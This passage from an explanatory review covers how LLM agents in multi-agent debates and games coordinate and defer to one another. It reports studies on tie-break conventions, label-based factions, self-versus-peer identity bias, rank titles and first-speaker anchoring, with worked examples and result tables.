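Despite these problems, agents can do worse if they refuse to make any arbitrary choice. In Hayler and colleagues' Brittle Bridge game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. One has to go first, and nothing about the players determines which. The researchers gave the models a guideline that warned against arbitrary conventions, including any role assignment that could just as well be reversed. With Grok 4.1 Fast playing both sides, the failure rate rose from 14% to 30% over 50 games, because each player waited for the other. The average score still improved, from about −150 to −16, since the penalty is 1,000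 points for a collapse and one point for each turn of waiting. GPT-5.2 failed in 10% of games with or without the guideline.

### When a tie-break becomes deference

Choosing the agent with the lowest number does no harm when the candidates are equally suitable, but when they differ, the rule ignores whatever the group knows about the difference. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) gives an example with two robots that both want to go to location G. One of them must go to H instead, and the job is finished when both have arrived.

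| | Steps to G | Steps to H |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Robot 2 | 4 | 8 |

The lowest-number rule guarantees that the robots agree, but here they agree on the slower plan. The rule gives G to Robot 1, so Robot 2 has to walk to H and the job takes eight steps. If Robot 2 got G instead, the job would take only the five steps Robot 1 needs to reach H.

Sinishaw and colleagues compared this rule with the models' own judgment on 100 maps, each with two to six robots. When robots wanted the same location, each robot's copy of the model chose which robot should get it. The copies could not communicate, but each was given the distances and told that the others were copies of the same model. For five of the seven models, the copies agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. Copies of Gemma 4 12B agreed in 99.0%, and copies of Llama 3.1 8B in only 60.6%.

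For all seven models, the job took between 0.28 and 2.76 fewer steps on average than under the lowest-number rule. The number of unfinished runs fell from 37 to 9 out of 3,500. However, Llama 3.2 3B found the best possible assignment less often, in 135 of its 500 runs compared with 145 under the rule. The experiment shows that most of these models could agree without relying on the numbers, but because the agents could see the distances, it does not measure how strongly they favor a low number when they have no other basis for choosing.

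On a question of fact, the agents' answers are rarely equally good. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another. A group that always adopts Agent 1's answer is right 70% of the time, while a group that takes a majority vote is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. The lowest-number rule does worse because it ignores two of the three answers, and an agent's number has no bearing on its accuracy.

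The convention is harmless if it only decides who chairs the discussion or reports the result of a vote. It becomes unearned deference when the agent it selects also supplies the answer. Du and colleagues' arithmetic script does this in a small way, because its code takes the first agent's answer when two agents still disagree at the end.

Models can also carry a convention into a situation where it does damage, as two versions of another game in Hayler and colleagues' study show. In Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and uses a letter to signal to the second player. In a symmetrical version, the pair can earn the maximum score whether A stands for card 1 and C for card 2 or the reverse. Almost all the programs that models wrote for this version used A for 1 and C for 2, and they scored close to the maximum even when paired with another model's program.

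In the original version, only the reverse code earns the maximum. The payoffs in the prompt make that clear, but some models still chose the alphabetical code, and scores between independently written programs fell. Choosing alphabetically had resolved a tie, but here it conflicted with the payoffs. Similarly, agents in a discussion could reasonably let Agent 1 go first or chair the group, but then also give its answer extra weight. Hayler and colleagues' games don't test whether this happens.

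But agents can defer to each other on facts even without a leader or numbers. In one of Grötschla and colleagues' transcripts, four agents had to choose coordinators for their network. Three had correctly worked out that every agent was linked to every other. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, announced that it was the center of a star network. Douglas and Stephen dropped their correct view and accepted this. Only Danielle noticed that it contradicted what two others had reported, and the group's solution was wrong. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accept what their neighbors tell them, so the others might have accepted Jeremy's message under any name.

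### Labels that several agents share

A label such as a team color can divide a group because, unlike a number that identifies one agent, it applies to several. In the "minimal group" experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel began publishing in 1970, people favored members of their own group even when the groups were arbitrary and they gained nothing by it.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* looked for a similar effect in groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents, which ran on three, four and five model families respectively. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader. Each round, every agent voted, then sent its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice. The group succeeded if one candidate received at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In the other game, called Exclusion, the agents voted one another out until only a few remained. Neither game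 had a right answer, and no agent gained anything by supporting its own kind.

The researchers varied what the agents were told about one another's model family. Some groups saw no family labels, some saw the true ones, and some saw shuffled labels that no longer matched the models. Because family names might carry a reputation, the researchers replaced them in other runs with colors such as teal and coral. Shuffled colors are the most arbitrary of these labels, since they have neither a reputation nor a connection to the model behind the agent.

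To find factions, the researchers recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote a peer had just sent it. They used these matches to sort the agents into clusters, then scored how closely the clusters corresponded to the labels the agents saw. For runs without labels, they compared the clusters with the true families instead. The score is close to 0 if the two groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The table gives the range of scores across group sizes.

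| What the agents saw | Leader election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No family label | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled colors | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

The factions followed the visible labels, even when the labels were arbitrary. In the nine-agent groups with shuffled colors, the clusters did not match the true model families (match scores were between −0.12 and 0.01). The pattern also held without the Gemma models, so it did not depend on that family.

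Agents from the same family might also have agreed because they write alike. To test this, the researchers measured how much probability each agent's underlying model assigned to its peers' messages. Messages from the same family were only slightly more probable, whether or not the agents could see labels. The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to each peer's vote, given everything the agent had read. Without labels, votes from the agent's own family and from other families were almost equally probable. With labels, votes from agents that shared its label became more probable, and when the labels were shuffled, this increase depended on the shared label, not the true family.

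The agents may have been using the labels to coordinate, much as they might use the lowest number. If so, the labels worked badly, because agents who vote for their own color split the vote, whereas agents who follow "the lowest number leads" all choose the same candidate. In a group of nine, a leader needs seven votes, and no color had more than four members. Compared with groups without labels, groups that saw true family names took 38–46% more rounds to elect a leader and generated 76–86% more tokens. Their success rate was 4% lower with nine agents and about 15% lower with 12 or 25. These differences come from the runs with family names, so they may not be the same for colors.

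Agents also formed factions in a third experiment, where they discussed science questions from GPQA-Diamond while electing a leader, whose answer became the group's. Groups that saw true family names were 9% less likely to succeed than groups without labels when they had nine members, and 11% less likely when they had 12. Some of that loss may come from groups that ran out of rounds before electing anyone. Family names could be informative, since one family may be better at science than another, but the agents still formed factions around them when the researchers shuffled the names to remove that information. Faction scores with shuffled names were 0.17 to 0.31, compared with 0.05 or less without labels.

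## Labels that mark ownership or rank

Some labels imply ownership or rank even when a developer assigns them arbitrarily. The words "your previous answer" mark a text as the agent's own, and a title such as "senior expert" suggests that its holder knows more than the others. Among copies of one model, neither label is informative, because the copies are equally able and an agent's own previous answer is on average no better than another agent's.

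Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates among five copies of a model to find out whether agents treat their own answers differently from their peers'. Each copy read its own previous answer and one peer's, then answered again. The researchers measured conformity and obstinacy, which in symbols are:

Conformity = P(new answer = peer's previous answer | the previous answers differed)

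Obstinacy = P(new answer = own previous answer | the previous answers differed)

Conformity and obstinacy can add up to less than 1 because an agent may switch to a third answer. When Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with a copy of itself on medical questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark, it took the copy's answer about four times as often as it kept its own (conformity 0.800, obstinacy 0.192).

### Separating belief from identity

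A high conformity rate doesn't prove that the label matters, because an agent may already have thought the peer's answer more likely. Choi, Zhu and Li separate the two explanations with a mathematical model in which an agent holds an amount of belief in each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total belief. Reading an answer adds to the belief in it, and the amount added can depend on whose answer it is.

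Let a be the agent's belief in its own previous answer and b its belief in the peer's. Let u be the weight that it adds for an answer marked as its own, v the weight that it adds for a peer's, and T the total belief in all answers after both additions. Then

Conformity = (b + v) ÷ T

Obstinacy = (a + u) ÷ T

and the gap between them is

Conformity − obstinacy = [(b − a) + (v − u)] ÷ T

The belief term, b − a, reflects what the agent thought of the two answers beforehand, while the identity term, v − u, reflects only whose answers they were.

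Suppose an agent has a belief of 3 in its own answer, 2 in the peer's and 0 in any other. It adds a weight of 1 for its own answer and 3 for the peer's, so the total, T, is 9. Conformity is (2 + 3) ÷ 9 = 5/9 and obstinacy is (3 + 1) ÷ 9 = 4/9. The agent initially favored its own answer but is now more likely to give the peer's.

If the agent can't tell which answer is its own, it has to weight them equally. With weights of 2 and 2, conformity is 4/9 and obstinacy is 5/9, so their order reverses. Choi, Zhu and Li define the Identity Bias Coefficient as the gap (conformity minus obstinacy) with labels minus the gap without them. Here it is 1/9 − (−1/9) = 2/9, which equals the identity term divided by T, (3 − 1) ÷ 9. The coefficient is positive when labels lead the agent to give the peer's answer more weight than its own, and negative when they lead it to favor its own answer, which is called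 self-bias.

The last step works only because the weights add up to 4 in both cases. If masking the labels had reduced both weights to 1, T would be 7, the gap without labels would be −1/7, and the coefficient would be about 0.25 instead of 0.22. The measured coefficient is still a valid comparison of two prompts, but it equals the identity term only if masking leaves the total weight unchanged.

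### What changed when the labels were gone

The standard prompt gave the agent's own answer first, under the words "This was your most recent opinion", and then the peer's answer, under a heading about other agents' opinions. The masked prompt listed both answers as opinions from agents, numbered 1 and 2, in random order. Choi, Zhu and Li compared the prompts on five models and four benchmarks. The table gives the gap between conformity and obstinacy on two of the benchmarks, medical questions and grade-school math.

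| Model | Medicine, with labels | Medicine, without | Math, with labels | Math, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.036 | −0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.124 | −0.096 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.190 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.302 | −0.157 |

The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which had coefficients of −0.015 on medicine and −0.145 on math. On math, Mistral-7B kept its own answer in 53.5% of disagreements when it saw the labels and in 45.9% when it did not.

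A gap as small as 0.024 without labels shows that masking hid the ownership of the answers, but not that the agents weighed the arguments. The agents are copies of one model, and they read the same two answers in random order with nothing to show whose is whose, so even an agent that always chose the upper answer would have an average gap of zero. Given this setup, Llama-3.1-8B's gap of −0.157 on medicine must come from chance or from some asymmetry that the masking left in place.

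The large gaps with labels are more informative, but the "your" label may not be their only cause. Masking also moved the agent's own answer from first place to a random position and changed the prompt's wording. Both prompts end by asking the agent to consider "these agents' opinions". In the standard prompt, that phrase most naturally refers to the peers alone, so an agent following the instruction might give the peer's answer extra weight.

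This could explain a conflict with the swap experiment by Batra and colleagues, in which agents favored whichever text was marked as their own. Even Llama-3.1-8B did so, although it showed the opposite bias in all four of Choi, Zhu and Li's comparisons. Moving the "own" slot had little effect in the swap experiment, so the wording is a more likely cause than the order. The coefficient may therefore depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

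One pair of transcripts shows this deference. The question describes a seven-month-old with persistent diarrhea after a stomach infection, and the correct answer is a temporary lack of lactase, the enzyme that digests lactose, the sugar in milk. With labels, an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B reached that answer again, then mentioned the other agent's opinion and switched to fructose intolerance. It reasoned that the infant might not tolerate lactose, which supports the answer it had just dropped. Without labels, the model kept the right answer and credited it to "Agent 1", the name the masked prompt had given to its own earlier text.

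### Less deference, about the same accuracy

Masking reduced harmful switches more than helpful ones. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of giving up a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while its rate of replacing a wrong answer with a peer's right one fell by only 14.9%. Yet when Choi, Zhu and Li compared the groups' accuracy for three models, it stayed largely the same across the four benchmarks.

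Deference can leave a vote unchanged. If two copies disagree and each adopts the other's answer, the count stays the same. Choi, Zhu and Li prove more generally that, in their model, if all agents draw their answers from the same beliefs, the expected probability of each answer stays the same from one round to the next, whatever the identity weights. Masking identities removes a distortion, but it gives the agents no new evidence about the question.

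Removing the labels can also do harm when an agent would otherwise have held stubbornly to a correct answer. Choi, Zhu and Li examined five instances in which Llama-3.1-8B started with the right answer, kept it with labels and lost it without them. In four, the agent weighed the responses evenly and settled on the wrong one, and in the fifth it wrote at length without stating a final answer.

The size of the effect also depends on the conditions of the debate. The coefficients were larger in the second round than in the first, so the bias can grow as a debate continues. They were smaller when the agents had different personas, such as doctor and programmer. For example, Qwen2.5-32B's coefficient fell from 0.584 to 0.390 on the medical questions. Qwen2.5-7B's coefficient was lower on every benchmark with four disagreeing peers than with one.

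One of these tests is weak evidence that agents ignore expertise. In groups running on Qwen2.5-7B, agents adopted the Doctor's answer in 52.2% of disagreements and the general Assistant's in 64.3%, and masking cut both rates by a third. But the published debate prompt doesn't include a peer's persona, so the agents could have recognized the Doctor only from its writing. Both personas were also roughly 80% accurate when they answered alone, so the agents had little reason to prefer the Doctor.

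### Recognizing an author without a label

Choi, Zhu and Li's agents had no way to recognize their own prose, because the peer's text came from the same model. In groups that mix models, style may reveal which model wrote a text even when the label is masked. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, had four commercial models analyze political statements, then asked two language models which family had written each analysis, with the writers' identities masked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right family for 70.4% of the texts, against 25% for guessing, and for 99.6% once it had seen 40 labeled examples. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing without examples and reached only 38.7% with them.

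Some clues to a model's identity are easy to spot. GPT-5.2 repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which stays in the transcript after names are deleted. Newer models can identify a text's source without being given examples. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single story, news article or op-ed and asked who wrote it. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right lab for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts by models from eight other labs. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude.

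Evidence that models can recognize their own writing, as opposed to a lab's style, is mixed. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can tell its own writing from that of people and other models after a sentence or two. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reviews contrary results. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct largely lost this ability once researchers corrected for length, and ten models tested showed no consistent self-recognition. Those models seemed to identify whichever answer they rated best as their own.

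In most of these tests, the researchers asked the model to name the author, which a debate prompt doesn't do. A model may still respond to its own style without being asked to identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants are more certain of their next words after reading text they wrote themselves than after reading another model's. Nobody has shown that this added certainty makes an agent in a masked debate keep its answer.

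The layout can reveal ownership too. Chat software often stores an agent's earlier answers as its own turns in the conversation, so removing names from the peers' messages leaves the agent's own answer clearly marked. An agent that reads messages from Agents 1 and 3 can also work out from the numbering that it is Agent 2. If the program removes the tags but always prints the agent's own answer first, any advantage from being first will look like self-bias.

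Incomplete masking can also mislead researchers. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured identity effects in the political-analysis pipeline that Dietrich used, where information about a model's identity can reach other agents by more than one route. Masking only the second-round exchange hid the overall effect because positive and negative effects canceled out. A small difference after partial masking is therefore weak evidence that identity doesn't matter.

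### When agents know a peer's model family

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether agents treat peers differently based on model family by telling them the peers' family. Twelve open-weight models received multiple-choice questions that each had already answered correctly alone, together with the answers of seven scripted peers who all chose the same wrong option. The peers gave a letter without an argument, so only their label varied.

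With unlabeled peers, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the prompt named a model's own family and labeled the peers as members of it, the rate was 16.4%, which is not a statistically significant rise. Labeling the peers "GPT" instead lowered the rate to 6.9%. The outside label reduced adoption more clearly than the shared label increased it, much as with arbitrary color labels in the same study. But GPT was the only outside family, so the drop could be specific to that name.

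The labels also changed the effect of a correct dissenter. In one set of runs, one of the seven peers gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues averaged the results over three kinds of label: model family, AI or human, and color. When all the peers shared the model's label, conformity to the wrong majority was about the same with a dissenter (16.4%) as without one (16.7%). When only the dissenter had the other label, conformity rose to 21.4%.

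Most of this disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Conformity to unlabeled peers halved to 6.7%, and the family labels no longer made a significant difference. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and each saw its peers' answers only once. The results apply best to systems that save money by having small models answer without reasoning.

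### Senior and junior agents

Labels of rank can also make agents more likely to conform. Conformity to the peers' wrong answer rose from 13.3% to 19.6% when Soffer and colleagues described the peers as safety-aligned, and fell to 6.2% when they described the peers as not safety-aligned. The models could not check either description. The peers followed a script, so the experiment could not show how a rank affects the agent that holds it.

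*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapts a 1972 experiment on people by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues. Two agents separately rated how positive a movie review was, from 0 to 1. They then learned each other's status, saw both ratings and gave a final rating. Barkett counted either agent as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's by more than 0.01.

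In the unequal conditions, one agent was a senior expert and team leader, and the other was a junior trainee. Barkett ran about 500 trials of each condition. Some paired two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and others paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Pair and status | First agent defers | Second agent defers |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Two copies, first agent senior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
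| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

When the two agents were copies of the same model, the senior deferred 18 percentage points less often than under equal status, and the junior deferred 15 points more often. In the pair with different models, the senior, GPT-4.1-nano, deferred 37.1% of the time, down from 75.7% under equal status, while the junior, GPT-3.5-turbo, deferred as often as before.

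Reversing the titles had almost no effect. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74.1% of trials when labeled the senior, and GPT-4.1-nano deferred in 77.1% when labeled the junior. Barkett concludes that ability overrides status and that the models have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5-turbo may have ignored titles, since its rate in the table stayed between 74% and 78% whatever its title. A sense of relative ability also doesn't explain why the stronger model deferred to the weaker one in three quarters of trials under equal status, far more often than it deferred to its own copy. Two copies probably gave the same or nearly the same rating more often than two different models did, and an agent can't move toward a rating it already shares. Reporting deference only for trials with a clear disagreement would help settle this.

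Along with the titles, the prompts stated whose judgment took precedence, so the agents may have been obeying the developer rather than responding to rank itself. Credentials alone seem to have much less effect than an instruction to defer. In a pilot study that listed only credentials and expertise, the two agents' deference differed by 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 35 points for the explicit titles.

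Role names can change how agents write but may not change the result. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) describes data-cleaning debates in which one Claude 4 Sonnet agent proposes corrections to a table and another criticizes them. The critic hedged its objections when it saw the role name "Generator" but rejected faulty steps outright when it saw only "Agent A". Yet 91.5% of cells were correct with role names and 89.8% without, a difference that chance could easily explain with 50 tasks.

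### Winning by not moving

A title with no instructions attached is a cleaner test. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used the referee system of Chan and colleagues, in which agents compare two pieces of writing, usually with no agreed right answer. One agent, called "General Public", opened a 12-turn discussion with a second agent that had one of nine titles, including Judge, Leader and Expert. Apart from the title, the second agent's prompt was the same. The agents ran on GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1.

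During the conversation, the General Public agent usually moved toward the verdict the titled agent had given after its first message. With DeepSeek R1 and an Expert as the titled agent, agreement rose from 82.5% to 95.0% on one set of 80 comparisons. This is consistent with deference to authority, but the General Public agent might have moved just as far toward a partner without a title.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues recorded discussions between two General Public agents, then changed only the second agent's title in the transcripts and asked both agents for their verdicts again. With no title, GPT-4o's second agent gave the same verdict as the first agent's opening one in 91.3% of the 80 comparisons. When its title was Judge, the figure was 53.8%. The first agent gave its opening verdict before the second had spoken, so the drop in agreement shows that the title made the second agent less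 inclined to follow the first.

The first agent was hardly more willing to follow a partner with a title than one without. With DeepSeek R1, the General Public agent agreed with its partner in 98.8% of comparisons by the fourth turn, whether the partner was a Judge or another General Public agent. It gave way in nearly every case where the two had differed. The title mattered because partners without one often gave way first.

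On a second set of 60 comparisons, however, titles barely changed how often DeepSeek R1's second agent agreed with the opening verdict, which was 85.0% to 91.7% of the time with a title and 86.7% without. In the original discussions, a title also gave GPT-4o's agents no influence over the General Public agent when they scored the two texts equally, which happened in 12% to 45% of cases.

This hypothetical example shows how much an agent can gain by resisting. Suppose two agents disagree, and each independently has a 75% chance of switching to the other's answer. The first agent's answer wins outright when that agent keeps its answer and the second switches, which happens about 19% of the time (0.25 × 0.75). The second agent's answer wins just as often. In the remaining cases, they swap answers or both keep their own.

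If a title cuts the first agent's chance of switching to 37%, about the rate of the senior GPT-4.1-nano in Barkett's study, its answer wins 0.63 × 0.75 = 47% of the time, and the second agent's wins 0.37 × 0.25 = 9%. The first agent's influence share rises from 50% to 84%, although the second agent is no more deferential than before. Prompting the first agent to be less agreeable could have the same effect without a title.

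In these discussions, titles seem to work more by making their holders resist than by making others yield. The evidence for this is strongest in Barkett's mixed pair and in several comparisons by Choi, Kwon and colleagues. It is weaker in Barkett's identical copies, where the junior's extra deference accounted for nearly half of the difference. But the safety credentials show that a label can also sway readers directly.

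*When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) proposes masking debate transcripts before a judge reads them, by removing speakers' names, professional titles, declarations of certainty and claims about how many agents agree. This could stop the judge from favoring a title. But an agent whose own prompt calls it the senior expert may already have refused to change its position during the debate, and the judge will then read a transcript in which the other side gave way.

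## Speaking first in a turn-by-turn discussion

A title can help an agent win a disagreement by making it less likely to change its answer. An agent that speaks first gets a similar benefit without a title, because in the opening round it has no other answer to switch to.

In the debates that Xu and colleagues ran, three agents spoke in turn for four rounds, so only the first of the twelve messages was independent of the rest. One debate asked what determines the standard dimensions of keys, the small metal bars that lock a gear or pulley to a rotating shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct answer, the diameter of the shaft, when it answered alone. In the debate it spoke third, after two copies of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had answered "the thickness of the key". It then gave that answer too, and all three agents kept it to the end. The correct answer never appeared in the transcript,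 so no agent could weigh or defend it.

### Why fair listeners still favor the first speaker

The first speaker can gain extra weight even if nobody in the group is especially deferential. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) mathematically models a group that has to agree on a number. Each member starts with a private estimate. The members announce their estimates in a fixed order, round after round, and everyone else updates after each announcement. In the simplest version, they all consider one another equally reliable, so each listener moves its estimate halfway to the speaker's.

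Suppose three members start with estimates of 10, 20 and 30. This is what happens in the first round:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| After Member 1 announces 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| After Member 2 announces 15 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| After Member 3 announces 17.5 | 15 | 16.25 | 17.5 |

After further rounds, the group settles on about 15.7, although the average of the private estimates is 20. If Member 3 spoke first and Member 1 last, the same three people would settle on about 24.3.

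Member 3 announces 17.5 instead of 30 because it has already moved its estimate toward those of Members 1 and 2. The others then treat 17.5 as if it were an independent opinion, so Member 1's estimate counts several times, once directly and again through every member who has heard it.

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that such a group always reaches agreement, and that each speaker's starting estimate carries more weight than that of anyone who speaks later. With the halfway rule, the weight of the i-th speaker among n members comes to

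2ⁿ⁻ⁱ ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

For three members, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Each speaker counts twice as much as the next, and the first has more than half the total weight however large the group.

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad next simulated groups whose members differed in reliability and had to judge how reliable the others were. A listener ignored a speaker who seemed far less reliable than itself and adopted the estimate of one who seemed far more reliable. The first speaker kept an advantage even when everyone else was more reliable, though the advantage shrank as its own reliability fell. Moving the most reliable member from first place to the middle or the end made the group much less likely to settle near that member's estimate.

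Language-model agents differ from the group members in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model in two ways. The members each have an estimate before anyone speaks, whereas a later agent in a sequential debate has usually written nothing yet. The members can also settle on a number between two estimates. Agents can't do this with the options of a multiple-choice question, so an agent will often follow the first speaker completely or not at all. The model shows that speaking order can bias a group of fairly sensible listeners, but Hartmann and Rafiee Rad found no established experimental evidence for this effect in human groups, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the bias among language models.

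### The same team in two orders

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. Each of their teams had one stronger agent and two copies of a weaker model. The researchers tested ten pairings, combining Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash with each of five weaker models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. When working alone, the stronger models answered 62.32% of the questions correctly on average, and the weaker ones 41.29%.

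Every team debated 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks in two speaking orders. The stronger agent spoke before the two weaker ones in one order and after them in the other. The models, questions and instructions stayed the same. The majority answer in the fourth round became the group's answer.

The stronger agent's influence share was 79.84% when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.78% with the stronger agent first and 66.43% with it last. The table gives the averages for each benchmark.

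| Benchmark | Influence share, strong first | Influence share, strong last | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82.21% | 63.15% | 75.00% | 73.90% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.75% | 53.63% | 60.71% | 58.59% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 81.06% | 45.23% | 53.95% | 49.30% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 81.35% | 73.32% | 85.45% | 83.95% |

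In all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark, the stronger agent had more influence when it spoke first, by 0.14 to 58.54 percentage points. Teams were more accurate with the stronger agent first in 30 combinations, less accurate in eight and equally accurate in two.

Speaking order mattered most on SuperGPQA, where the teams were least accurate, and mattered least on the algebra problems. A later agent can check algebra by working through it, but may have no way to check a claim about an obscure subject. That would explain the pattern, although Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

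Influence share covers only about 45% of the questions, so a shift of 21 points changes the outcome on roughly nine or ten questions in every hundred. Accuracy changes by only 2.34 points, partly because some of those outcomes replace one wrong answer with another, and some replace a right answer from the weaker side with a wrong one from the stronger.

An agent that speaks last loses less influence if it is much stronger than the other agent. For each additional percentage point between the two models' solo scores, the stronger one lost about 0.39 points less influence by speaking last. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite have fairly close solo scores, 52.60% and 44.35%. On SuperGPQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of influence fell from 80.49% when it spoke first to 21.95% when it spoke last. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini are much further apart, at 72.04% and 36.46%, and the stronger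 model's share fell only from 89.31% to 69.60%. The loss of accuracy did not clearly depend on the gap in solo scores.

### Speaking late or being outnumbered

Being outnumbered, as well as speaking last, may reduce the stronger agent's influence, and these results do not separate the two effects. When the stronger agent speaks last, it has just read two messages from copies of a single model. The second copy had read the first one's answer before writing its own, so the two will often agree. Xu and colleagues deliberately kept the two weaker agents next to each other so that their effect on each other would be the same in both orders, but this means the stronger agent faces a majority only when it speaks last.

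Testing the omitted order, with the stronger agent between the two weaker ones, would help explain the stronger agent's losses when it speaks last. It would read one opposing answer before its first message instead of two. If its influence share stayed near 80%, the likelier cause would be the opposing majority, and if the share fell to about 59%, it would be the loss of the opening turn. A result in between would be harder to interpret, because an agent in the middle can also address the last speaker before that speaker has answered.

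Changing the team would better separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of being outnumbered. With one strong agent and one weak one, neither can be outnumbered, so any effect of swapping them must come from the order. A team of two strong agents and one weak one would be a harder test, because a weak agent that gained influence by speaking first would do so against a majority.

Even one-on-one debates show an advantage for the agent that speaks first. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had two agents argue for and against proposals such as making all museums free, each trying to convince the other. The study was mainly about how rude behavior affects the length of debates, but it also recorded how often the first speaker won.

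| Model | Opener wins when arguing for | Opener wins when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 57.8% | 62.3% |

The agent that spoke first won more than half the time whichever side it argued, so the advantage doesn't come from one side having the easier case. A majority can't explain it either, because there were only two agents.

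Some of the first speaker's advantage could come from the turn-taking itself, because the second speaker gets the first opportunity to concede. Suppose that every message after the first has the same chance, q, of being a concession. The first speaker then wins with probability 1 ÷ (2 − q). If debates average eight messages, q is 1/7 and the first speaker wins about 54% of the time. Polite debates in the study averaged between 7.7 and 9.5 messages, so this effect seems too small to explain win rates of 58% to 69%. This estimate is rough, though, because the lengths of the polite debates varied less than a constant chance of conceding would imply.

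Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest two causes. One is anchoring, in which the first piece of information pulls later judgments toward it. The other is the agreeableness that models acquire when companies train them to please users. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because the proposals have no correct answer.

### Reading before committing to an answer

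Comparing sequential and simultaneous protocols helps explain why later agents follow the first. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them in pairs, choosing among five verdicts. A debate ended when the agents agreed or after four rounds.

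In the simultaneous protocol, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of disputes when debating Claude and 0.6% when debating Gemini. Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41%.

GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude much more often when it spoke second. When the two answered in parallel, they gave the same verdict in the first round 66.1% of the time. When they took turns and Claude went first, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round because GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict as Claude. First-round disagreements therefore fell by roughly 70%. Similarly, Gemini agreed with either partner in about 53% of first rounds in parallel and in about 90% when it spoke second.

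Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that estimates three tendencies at once. Each figure in the table is an odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds of choosing a verdict. A value of 1 means no effect.

| What raises the odds of a verdict | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gave it in the previous round | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| A peer gave it in an earlier round | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
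| A peer gave it earlier in the same round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

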